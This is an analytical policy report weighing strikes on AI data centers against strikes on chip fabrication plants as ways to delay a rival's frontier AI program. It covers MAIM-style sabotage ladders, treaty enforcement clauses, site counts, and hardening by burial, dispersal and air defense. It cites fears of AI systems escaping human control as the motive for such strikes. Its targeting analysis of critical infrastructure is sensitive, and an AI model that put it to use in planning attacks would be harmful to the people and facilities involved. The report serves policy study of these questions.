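# Attacking AI Data Centers or Chip Factories: Which Would Delay a Frontier AI Program More, and at What Cost

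## What are the two kinds of target, and who has proposed striking them?

A frontier AI program is a company's or a state's effort to build the most capable AI systems of its time. Such programs depend on AI chips, processors that do the enormous amount of arithmetic needed to train and run a model. The owners keep these chips in data centers, large buildings with a heavy power supply and cooling. A few companies, mostly in East Asia, make the chips.

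Since 2023, several writers on AI policy have argued that a government might one day have to stop another country's AI program by force. Some fear a system that escapes human control, some fear a rival that gains overwhelming military power, and many fear both. The government could attack the data centers where AI chips run or the plants that make new chips. The literature has given far more attention to data centers.

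### From wafer to data center

An AI chip begins in a fab, a factory that makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A logic fab makes the processor, the part that calculates. Its machines use light to print the circuit onto the wafer in many layers. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds.

A different plant, usually owned by a different company, makes the memory. A fast processor sits idle if data reach it too slowly, so frontier AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips to move more data at once. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a yardstick, has 80 gigabytes of HBM.

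The processor and memory then go to an advanced packaging plant, which must mount them side by side on a common base with very fine wiring before they can work as one AI chip. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes most of the processors, calls its version of this step CoWoS.

After testing, manufacturers build the chips into servers and ship them to a data center. Before the chips can do any work for an AI program, the operator must install the servers, connect thousands of them through a fast network, and supply power and cooling.

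The AI chip supply chain depends on a few companies. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips and say that two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. The four lead authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. They add that China's domestic supply chain is still young but already produces some notable AI chips. Neither chip factories nor data centers serve AI alone, since some of the same manufacturing processes also make smartphone chips, and data centers often house AI chips next to ordinary ones.

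### Stock and flow

The compute stock is all the AI chips installed and working at a given moment. The compute flow is the number of new AI chips delivered per month or year. If an attack destroys the stock, new deliveries can rebuild it, while an attack that stops the flow keeps the stock from growing but leaves the installed chips working.

An attack on data centers destroys part of the existing stock of AI chips, while an attack on logic fabs, memory plants or packaging plants cuts the supply of new ones. The stock also loses chips over time, because they typically have a useful life of only a few years, but production has been growing every year. Analysts describe the stock's growth by its doubling time, which is how long the stock takes to double on its current trend. To add up chips of different makes, they use the H100-equivalent, which states any set of AI chips as the number of H100s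 with the same computing power.

Scher and colleagues make this distinction in their proposed trade rules. Sales of finished chips between members of their agreement would have a presumption of approval, because a chip adds to a country's capacity for only a few years. But that presumption would not cover sales of chipmaking equipment, because a plant can keep adding chips for many years, even after its owner has left the agreement.

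They also answer the objection that destroying existing chips achieves little because new ones will soon outnumber them many times over. They reply that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world total. A program that already has enough chips for a dangerous training run will still have enough, however small that share becomes. But the objection does hold for a program that needs ten times its present compute, because nearly all of that compute will come from new chips. Which consideration matters more depends on how far the program still has to go, which is hard for an outsider to know.

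### Why compute and not ideas or people

AI progress depends on compute, algorithms, data and skilled staff, and of these, compute is the one that occupies buildings. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls compute "amenable to direct control", unlike algorithms and data, which are intangible. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, wrote in *War in Iran and AI* (April 2026) that compute is the main physical input to AI and that the war was much less likely to disrupt labor or data. AI programs also cannot do without compute. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, writes that the more computing power companies amass, "the better AI models they can produce."

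An algorithm, by contrast, is knowledge that is copied in many places, and the people who devised it can write it down again. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, though they think a few hundred may be critical.

That knowledge survives an attack on hardware, which limits what any such attack can do. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year, or nine over two years. At that rate, a program that lost eight ninths of its chips could, two years later, train an equally capable model in the same time on the remaining ninth. This calculation is optimistic for the program, because researchers need chips for the experiments that yield better algorithms, so their progress would probably slow. Because better algorithms can make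 up for lost chips, Scher and colleagues want to restrict some AI research as well as chips.

### Airstrikes on "rogue" data centers

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought this was far too little. In a TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) called for halting large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, closing all large chip clusters, and setting a ceiling on training compute that would fall over time. Governments and militaries would not be exempt. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a war less than a violation of the halt.

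He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. When critics accused him of calling for nuclear strikes, he denied it and said he meant that governments should be ready to destroy such a data center even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them.

He mentions the supply of new chips once in his list of measures, when he asks governments to track every GPU sold (graphics processing units are the most common kind of AI chip). He does not suggest bombing the factories that make them.

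Readers who discussed Yudkowsky's article online disagreed mainly about how the probability of ruin affects the case for his proposal. One reader, who put the chance of ruin at around 1 percent, argued that nearly everybody would call the proposal deranged at those odds, while everybody would support it at 50 percent or more. Another replied that 1 percent of eight billion people is 80 million deaths, which would justify decades of safety research. That reply is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't justify airstrikes, which carry large risks of death themselves.

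Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares returned to the subject in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue that a treaty would need real monitoring and enforcement because some governments might remain reckless.

### A ladder of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* came out in March 2025, and its three authors were closer to power than Yudkowsky. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Yudkowsky had asked for a treaty and for force against those who stayed outside it. Hendrycks and colleagues instead started from what they expect rival states to do without a treaty.

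They argue that a state racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, will either lose control of the system, which endangers everybody, or keep control and be able to dominate everybody. They reason that its rivals cannot accept either result and, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, will sabotage this one before it succeeds. Every state can foresee this, so each has a reason not to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and claim that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

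They think states should make the threat orderly by agreeing on which responses are mild and which are severe. Their example is a ladder that starts with espionage and rises to covert sabotage, such as hidden interference with a training run, then to open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that serve them, then to physical attacks on the same kinds of site, and finally to broader hostilities.

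In their survey of ways to disable a rival's project, Hendrycks and colleagues mention chip fabrication only under covert sabotage, as something insiders might tamper with, and not under physical attack. They recommend building more chip plants in the United States so that it depends less on Taiwan. They also think physical attacks of any kind are "likely unnecessary".

Hendrycks and colleagues place a large attack on many data centers at the top of the ladder, above an attack on a single site and beside threats to assets that have nothing to do with AI. If a rival spreads its chips over dozens of sites, a strike big enough to set it back therefore belongs, on their ladder, among the broader hostilities that the lower rungs should help to avoid.

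Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say more about the supply chain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, but they write about blocking it. They describe data centers as too large and too hot to hide easily underground from conventional attack. In their view, a powerful state could block deliveries of top AI hardware for months or even years, because its supply chain is easy to disrupt. Blocking might mean a naval blockade, an export ban or pressure on a supplier. They do not specify which, and they do not mention bombing a fab.

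Critics dispute whether rivals would believe such threats. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (April 2025) argues that outsiders cannot see a dangerous AI capability coming in time to respond, because capabilities grow gradually and surprise even the developers. It proposes drawing the red line, the threshold that triggers a response, much earlier, at advanced chip fabrication or at the concentration of compute in data centers, both of which governments can watch. The essay does not explicitly propose striking a fab, but a red line at fabrication makes little sense without consequences for those who cross it.

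### Force in a draft treaty

In November 2025, MIRI proposed a draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, to be led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, slightly below the scale of models near the frontier in mid-2025, and require supervision of smaller runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Other inspectors would track new chips from the logic fab and the memory plant through packaging to installation.

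Article XII covers the use of force, which it calls "Protective Actions". Except in emergencies, governments must first try milder means such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They may then sabotage AI development by cyber operations, seize chip clusters, use military force against "AI hardware", and physically disable facilities or assets "directly enabling AI development". They must state publicly what they are attacking and why, and stop once the threat is gone.

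The draft's term "AI hardware" does not cover a chip plant, because it means AI chips and networking, power and cooling equipment, and chipmaking equipment is defined separately. The clause about enabling assets might cover one. A later article on withdrawal gives chipmaking equipment as its example of an asset that enables superintelligence, and Article XII also applies to violations of Article VI, which deals with chip production. A government that wanted to strike an undeclared fab could cite these passages. Its opponents would point to the word "directly" and argue that a fab is several steps removed from any AI system. Scher and colleagues do not settle the question, and their commentary on force refers in general terms to "narrowly targeted airstrikes".

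The precedents they cite, though, are Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the American airstrikes of June 2025, which were partly aimed at Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow. Centrifuges and enrichment plants produce nuclear material, so in the terms used here they belong to the flow, and their closest counterpart in AI would be a chip plant, not a data center.

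The policy proposals mostly leave out strikes on chip plants, but *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, a simulation write-up published on an online forum, openly treats the plants as targets and gives the option its fullest treatment. It estimates the delays from strikes on the largest data centers, strikes on the chip supply chain, both together, and attacks that continue as the victim rebuilds. Its author is skeptical of relying on such strikes.

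### What a strike would be for

Data centers or chip plants can each look like the obvious choice, depending on what the attacker wants.

A government may want to stop a particular training run or deployment that it believes is weeks or months from disaster. Hendrycks's example is a fleet of AI systems doing AI research without humans, which he expects would take months to reach superintelligence and MIRI fears could go faster. Destroying the data center would interrupt such a project, while destroying a fab would not, because the project uses chips that are already installed. But developers routinely save copies of a model during training, and if one survives elsewhere, they can resume on other chips.

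A government may instead want to slow a rival program for years, to gain time for safety research or to preserve the balance of power. While compute is doubling quickly, most of the chips the program will use in several years do not exist yet, and new deliveries can replace existing chips that are destroyed. This goal therefore seems to favor striking the plants, or both kinds of target together.

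Or a group of governments may want to enforce an agreement, as in Yudkowsky's article and MIRI's draft. The target then depends on the violation, with a strike on a hidden cluster reducing the stock of chips and a strike on a hidden fab reducing the flow of new ones. In an open race, the victim orders more chips. But under an agreement that already tracks new chips, a violator who loses a secret data center has trouble filling another one, so a single strike could do lasting damage to its program. Yudkowsky's demands to track every GPU sold and to use airstrikes therefore depend on each other, and airstrikes would achieve much less without the tracking.

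## How many sites hold AI chips, and how many make them?

Most public figures on AI chips are estimates by Epoch AI, based on company accounts, analysts' reports, building permits and satellite images. Researchers can observe data centers directly, and a campus that draws as much power as a city is hard to miss. The companies that make the chips are few and well known, but people writing about strikes on the plants have mostly described them in general terms instead of counting them.

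### Who owns the compute stock

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies a world total of about 20 million. Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent, or about a million H100-equivalents, and their share has been falling.

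The H100-equivalent measures rated speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak number of low-precision operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's seventh-generation processors, each rated about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure ignores a chip's memory capacity and how well thousands of chips work together, and Epoch AI warns that it may not reflect how Huawei's chips perform in practice.

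These totals also somewhat exceed the compute installed in data centers, because Epoch AI counts a chip when its maker delivers it to the first customer. That customer may only assemble servers, and installing the chip in a data center can take weeks or months more. Epoch's figure rose from "over 15 million" in January 2026, as reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), to about 20 million by April. New deliveries probably explain part of the increase and better data the rest.

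China's share is the least certain number here. The 5 percent leaves out smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and the top of that range would roughly double the Chinese total. The online strike simulation mentioned earlier assumes that China's share starts at about 14 percent and will fall to 9. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* attempts its own count and expresses hope that the American government secretly has a better one.

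Ownership also doesn't establish location, because American companies build data centers in other countries. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) sorts sites by location using publicly disclosed expansion plans. If companies carry out these plans, AI data centers will have 48.5 gigawatts of capacity in 2030, with 35.3 gigawatts (73 percent) in the United States, 2.5 in China and 1.4 in the United Kingdom. The Chinese figure is probably too low, because it leaves out any plans that operators have not disclosed.

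### The largest data centers

Epoch AI's catalog of large AI data centers counts nearby buildings, usually within 10 kilometers of each other, as one data center if they share an owner or operator. The latest version lists 99 data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, which is the electrical capacity for the computers, excluding cooling. The largest is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with 1,246 megawatts and the equivalent of almost 1.5 million H100s. Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft each run one of the next four, which hold about 770,000 to 1 million H100-equivalents apiece.

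The ranking of the largest AI data centers changes from month to month. Colossus 2 led in September 2026 with about 946 megawatts. By early November an Amazon site had passed it with 1,037, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), but Colossus 2 has since regained the lead. These gaps are within the margin of error. About 80 percent of the power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 946 megawatts could easily have a capacity of 700 or 1,300.

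The largest single AI site in August 2024 had 80,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI finds that this record has doubled every seven months since. The record for power use at a single site has doubled more slowly, every ten months, because newer chips do more work per watt. The largest site under construction should reach about 2,260 megawatts in 2028.

Chinese sites are much smaller. In November 2026 an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the capacity of Huawei's Horinger data center at 7 percent of that of Colossus 2. Estimates for China are also less certain than those for the United States. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the catalog, shows that on a single day in November the estimate for another Huawei site fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while its estimated power hardly changed. The estimate fell because the analysts had revised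 their view of which chips were inside. Satellite images show the building and its cooling equipment, but analysts have to infer which chips it holds.

### How many sites hold half of a country's compute, or nine tenths?

In September 2026 the catalog had 86 sites, and Epoch AI estimated that they held 44 percent of global AI compute. No one has published how many sites hold half or nine tenths of one country's compute, but the catalog allows a rough calculation.

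The five largest sites have 28 percent of the catalog's 15.7 gigawatts, and the other 94 average about 120 megawatts each. Half of the capacity is therefore in at most 34 sites, and nine tenths is in at most 86. These are upper limits because the 94 sites differ in size, and counting the largest first reaches half the capacity with fewer sites.

If the United States hosts about 70 percent of the world's compute and nearly all of the compute in the catalog, then half of American compute is in about 75 sites at most. The real number is probably smaller. In the simulation of strikes, which uses the same data on large sites, a few dozen sites hold the majority of a country's compute. A few dozen is therefore a reasonable estimate for half of American compute. The five largest sites hold perhaps an eighth of the world's compute.

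The number of sites that hold nine tenths of American compute is much harder to estimate, because most of the remaining chips are in sites that the catalog leaves out. Ten million H100-equivalents could fill 200 sites with 50,000 each or 1,000 sites with 10,000 each, and public sources do not show how large the sites are. A fair guess is several hundred sites, but the true number could be much lower or higher.

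China has far less compute, so it may have fewer important sites even though none is very large. A stock of one million H100-equivalents would fill about twelve data centers the size of Horinger, which now holds an estimated 81,000. Other Chinese sites in the log hold around 50,000 each. If those sizes are typical, roughly ten sites hold half of China's compute. But if much of it is in small clusters at universities, cloud companies and local governments, the number could be many times higher.

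### The count depends on the cutoff

The catalog mainly covers sites that will reach roughly 100 megawatts when complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States. The list would be much longer with a lower cutoff or with planned sites included. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 campuses above 100 megawatts announced since 2021. Many may never open, but if even a third do, the number of very large sites will roughly double.

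*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of the number of data centers worldwide, most of which hold few AI chips or none. Pilz and Heim said their count was probably too low because it missed many company-run and Chinese facilities.

| What the count includes | Number | Named in |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centers in the catalog, mostly planned for 100 megawatts or more | 99 | Epoch AI |
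| Campuses above 100 megawatts announced since 2021, finished or not | more than 350 | Uptime Intelligence |
| AI-oriented data centers, including plans up to 2030 | 391 | *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* |
| Data centers of every kind above 10 megawatts | 335 to 1,325 | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| Data centers of every kind above 0.1 megawatts | 10,000 to 30,000 | Koopmanschap and Barten |

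The 391 AI-oriented sites make up 4 percent of the data centers in the dataset, but by 2030 they would have 29 percent of the power capacity. AI compute is much more concentrated in big buildings than ordinary computing is.

### What an outsider can see

An attacker can only target sites it knows about. In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues propose finding the largest clusters first, with those above 10,000 H100-equivalents located on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day, those above 100 by the hundredth, and the rest within two years. They assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few clusters are enormous and most are tiny. If so, authorities would register most of the world's chips almost at once, though registering most of the clusters would take much longer.

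The schedule relies on owners reporting their chips, manufacturers handing over sales records and inspectors visiting the buildings. Without an agreement, a rival government would have to rely on its intelligence services, satellites and public records. For checking on another country, Scher and colleagues rate satellite and aerial surveillance as very useful at 10,000 H100-equivalents and above and somewhat useful at 1,000, but they don't rate it as useful at 100.

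Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, arrive at the same threshold of 10,000 by asking at what size each method of detection stops working. A data center with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size. One with 1,000 needs only the kind of cooling that hospitals and supermarkets have, and one with 100 fits into a shipping container. They admit that their threshold depends on a single test, in which a researcher's image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in a sample but missed all the small ones, of which there were only four. Intelligence agencies may do better than one researcher with public images, but deliberate hiding makes sites harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though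 they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

They also use chip ownership to set a rough upper limit on how much could be hidden. They count 20.2 million AI chips in the world, of which public sources link 15.7 million to a named owner. (They write "chips", but the figures match Epoch's totals in H100-equivalents.) Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese companies and the rest to smaller owners. Much of that remainder is probably traceable too, which leaves roughly a million chips whose owners outsiders can't identify. This is a very generous upper limit on the largest secret cluster, since reaching it would require all the unidentified chips to be in one place.

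Many data centers are between about 10 and 100 megawatts, which is big enough for satellites to pick out but mostly too small for the public catalog. A government that looked for them would probably have a much longer list than any researcher does. How far down that list it had to go would depend on its purpose. Scher and colleagues calculate that 10,000 H100s could reach their treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in little more than a day, 1,000 in about twelve days and 100 in about four months. A state enforcing such a treaty would therefore have to worry about clusters that satellites cannot reliably find. A state that feared only a rival's most advanced project would care mainly about the giant sites, as long as frontier training happens there.

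### Training spread over several sites

That last condition may not hold. In distributed training, developers split one training run among computers in different places. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in this technique to let many data centers "effectively act as one", and they mention that clusters of about 5,000 chips could be parts of a large run. A project that split a million H100-equivalents into clusters of that size would have 200 sites of about 5 megawatts each, too small for satellites to find reliably.

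Splitting a training run across distant sites takes extra time and engineering effort, because connections between sites are much slower than those inside a building. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to train in a few large data centers as long as nobody restricts them, and to turn to highly distributed training if they have to hide. A program that feared an attack would have a similar reason to spread out. The threat of attack could thus increase the number of sites that matter, and a count made in peacetime would then be too low.

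Even without distributed training, an AI company's compute is rarely all in buildings owned by one company. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI rents most of its chips from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and that Anthropic gets most of its from Amazon and Google. An Epoch AI table lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, an older site that SpaceXAI owns. One building can also hold chips serving many unrelated customers. Counting a frontier AI program's data centers therefore involves knowing both its buildings and its contracts, which can change faster.

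Hidden and scattered sites are hard to find, so Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips, starting from the narrow supply chain that makes them.

### The plants that make the chips

Five companies make Nvidia-type chips, counting ASML, which supplies the lithography machines. TSMC makes the processors and dominates advanced packaging, where Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative at a comparable scale or yield. Three companies make high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

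The number of plants is less clear. According to the strike simulation, one can count the world's frontier logic fabs and CoWoS plants "on two hands". Koopmanschap and Barten similarly write that only a handful of fabs, packaging facilities, memory producers and lithography suppliers exist. Neither gives a list. Both claims are plausible, because one company runs nearly all of the logic and packaging they refer to, and a leading-edge fab is one of the most expensive buildings in the world. But the actual count could easily exceed ten.

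The claim leaves out memory. Adding three memory manufacturers adds at least three sites, and probably more, because a company may make the memory chips in one plant and stack them in another. The count also depends on what "frontier" means. Huawei's AI chips come from 5 to 7 nanometer-class processes, which Epoch AI describes as a disadvantage Huawei is stuck with, but they still train and run models. If the count includes every fab that could make a useful AI chip, not only those that make the best ones, it will also include older plants that now make phone processors and other goods.

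Counting each fab separately would also change the total a great deal, because a chipmaker's campus can contain several fabs, each with its own production lines. Epoch treats neighboring data center buildings as a single site, so a fair comparison should treat neighboring fabs the same way.

TSMC currently seems to do its logic and advanced packaging at about ten campuses or fewer. Making everything an Nvidia-type chip needs, including memory, probably takes between ten and a few dozen plants, though that range is a judgment rather than a count. Either number is smaller than the several hundred data centers that hold nine tenths of American compute, and it may be smaller than the number that hold half.

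The plants also depend on each other, whereas if one data center stops, the others keep running. A long stoppage in logic, memory or packaging would eventually hold up the other two steps, however many plants were still working. Counting all the plants in the chain therefore overstates how much of it would have to stop before deliveries did.

The number of plants is likely to rise. Demand for AI chips is growing, manufacturers are adding capacity, and governments want plants on their own soil. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that the United States build them domestically. Hidden plants are a smaller worry than hidden data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert fab for frontier AI chips infeasible today because of its size and complexity, and they expect it to remain so for some years. Most existing plants are outside the United States and China, which complicates any plan to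 attack them.

### China's own chips

Chinese AI programs get chips from two supply chains. One makes Nvidia's chips, which reach China through legal sales or smuggling. In the other, which is domestic, SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes processors for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and CXMT, China's leading memory chipmaker, is the main hope for domestic high-bandwidth memory.

Analysts measure China's domestic chip supply chain more by capacity than by number of plants. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives what it calls a conservative estimate of SMIC's output on processes of 7 nanometers and below: 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In its baseline scenario, Huawei needs at most 20,000 of those wafers to make millions of processors a month. Huawei is also building its own fabs, and SemiAnalysis notes that American export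 controls do not cover all of them. The number of advanced logic fabs in China is therefore growing, and outsiders may not have a complete list.

But the number of logic fabs is a poor guide to how many AI chips China can make, because memory is scarcer. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028, after Chinese production has grown. Nvidia also gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte now, and will get about nine times as much by 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China will produce for it in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

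*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the gap still higher. It argues that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. Taken literally, this means that Huawei now makes less than one two-hundredth of what Nvidia does. That is hard to reconcile with the ownership data, in which Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China. Both sources indicate a very large gap, but the exact multiple is uncertain.

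For the near future, a Chinese program's supply of new chips depends heavily on plants outside China. The Council estimates that if the United States allowed exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026, the chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. If exports stay small and domestic memory production grows as expected, the plants that matter to China will increasingly be those of SMIC, Huawei and CXMT, for which outsiders have the least reliable figures.

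## Can data centers and chip plants be protected against attack?

Companies choose sites for AI data centers mainly for cheap power and available land, and most of the buildings stand above ground in plain view. Connor Martin's *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026) attributes the vulnerability of data centers to their size, fixed locations and integrated systems. Integration matters because even undamaged chips cannot run without power, cooling and a network. When Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, water from the fire suppression systems caused part of the damage.

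Chip plants are also large, immobile and dependent on steady power and water, but their owners have fewer ways to reduce these weaknesses. A data center consists of thousands of similar server racks, so its owner can bury some, move some abroad or spread them over many buildings. The parts of a fab depend on one another more closely, so they are harder to separate.

### Burial

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a data center takes three to five times longer to build underground. They add that burial is expensive and makes cooling and later expansion harder. The estimate is important to their case for deterrence, but they give no citation, example or calculation for it. Hendrycks and Khoja give no figure for how long underground construction would take.

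*Computing at Sea* (2026), a paper on offshore data centers, says that a very large data center on land typically takes 18 to 36 months from groundbreaking to full capacity. If building one underground takes three to five times as long, it would take roughly four and a half to fifteen years. A buried copy of Colossus 2 begun now would then open in 2031 at the earliest, about three years after an above-ground site with nearly twice its power.

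The multiplier may be too high for some sites. *Computing at Sea* attributes much of the ordinary building time to planning approvals, labor shortages and the wait for a grid connection, which exceeds five years in several major markets. An owner who digs during that wait might open a buried site not much later than an ordinary one. An owner with its own power plant has no such wait, so excavation would add its full duration to the schedule.

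Burying a data center would also be expensive because of the delay. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million. If burial added three years, the delay would cost over $1.5 billion, not including the digging, for a site less than a tenth the size of Colossus 2.

Cooling is a problem for buried data centers because nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat, which has to be brought to the surface. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, note that a rack of AI chips can need over 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for an ordinary rack.

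Underground data centers exist in old mines, caves and Cold War bunkers, but they were mostly a small business until recently. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) describes an expensive niche that drew new interest after the strikes on Amazon. Semafor reported in 2025 that the first customers of several American bunker builders were mainly cryptocurrency firms. One builder had priced an underground data center with executive suites at $64 million, and three companies were competing for a site of 150,000 square feet, which is somewhat larger than the historical average data center but tiny compared with a frontier campus.

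The seabed is a worse place to hide a data center than underground. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, studied whether a state could carry out a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater. They found that power and cooling were manageable, but that connecting the chips and making the hands-on repairs that large runs need were severe obstacles. They think a state that wanted to hide a data center would more likely put it underground or disguise it as another kind of industrial building.

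### Dispersal, air defense and sites abroad

The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case of a government changing its plans after an attack. It had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus covering 10 square miles of Abu Dhabi, led by the Emirati company G42 with American partners. Officials began to reconsider after Iran's strikes, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (September 2026). Four of its six unnamed sources said the project would now probably become a network of data centers across the country.

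The first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster, is to continue with some added protection. For the rest, officials are considering underground buildings, with mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. Three sources said the new design includes drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming. Another mentioned blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling.

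None of this is certain. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviews the project's details. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect cost and schedule. Figures on cost and schedule would best test the claim that hardening is too slow to be worthwhile, and the Emirati project may eventually provide them.

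Dispersing data centers can reduce the share of capacity lost in an attack, though it doesn't make any single building stronger. If the UAE split 5 gigawatts equally among ten sites, an attacker able to destroy three of them would remove 30 percent of the capacity, whereas one successful attack on a single campus could remove most of it. But the operator would have to spread its training runs over slower connections, and the government would have to defend ten places. One air defense battery can cover a whole campus, so a country with few interceptors may have to choose which dispersed sites to leave uncovered.

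How well air defense works also depends on the attacker. The Emirati measures suit an enemy that sends drones and ordinary missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues consider an attack by a superpower, and they see no defense against hypersonic missiles, which maneuver at more than five times the speed of sound.

Another option is to move abroad, as Ukraine did in 2022 when it transferred government data to foreign data centers, out of reach of Russian missiles. The Atlantic Council (2026), an American think tank, notes that this left the country dependent on network links that the war also threatened. It suggests designating cloud systems as critical infrastructure, which would give them priority for air defense and guaranteed power. An AI program that moved abroad would also have to trust a foreign government with its chips, and the host country may not stay safe. The Gulf states marketed themselves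 as safe havens until the war there. The Tony Blair Institute points out that data centers in every region are vulnerable to accidents as well as attacks, citing a fire in South Korea that took AI applications offline.

Vogt and Kollars think data centers inside the United States and China have some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks because of their location. That protection comes largely from the attacker's fear of retaliation, not from anything the operator builds. It would be weakest in the situation MAIM describes, in which a rival believes its survival is at stake.

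Private operators have done less than the UAE, at least in public. Amazon promised to replace its damaged equipment, and most of its affected customers resumed work in other regions from backups or copied data. Martin argues that neither Amazon nor the other American cloud companies in the Gulf can reasonably assure customers that there won't be another attack. The news outlet Rest of World lists safer locations and separating military from civilian systems among the remaining options, and finds none of them easy. In the United States, the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls on Congress to update data center security through a single federal framework.

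### Why a fab is harder to bury or split

A wafer typically spends about three months in a fab and goes through hundreds of steps. Each layer of the circuit must line up with the one below to within a few nanometers. The fab therefore needs air with almost no dust, floors that hardly vibrate, and an unbroken supply of very pure water, gases and chemicals.

Volume is a bigger obstacle to burying a chip plant than vibration, which can be low in solid rock. A clean room usually has a level of fans and filters above it and another of pumps and pipes below, so the excavation would have to be much larger than the clean room itself. Some of the gases are toxic or catch fire easily, and a leak would be harder to vent underground. The owner would also have to bring new machines underground every few years, and the largest lithography machines weigh well over 100 tons.

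Fabs run day and night because the machines are too expensive to leave idle and because a stoppage can ruin the wafers in progress. After a winter storm cut off power in Texas in February 2021, Samsung's plant in Austin needed more than a month to return to normal output. Even with a suitable cavern, a company could not easily move a working fab underground, because it would have to stop production for the move and then retune the whole process.

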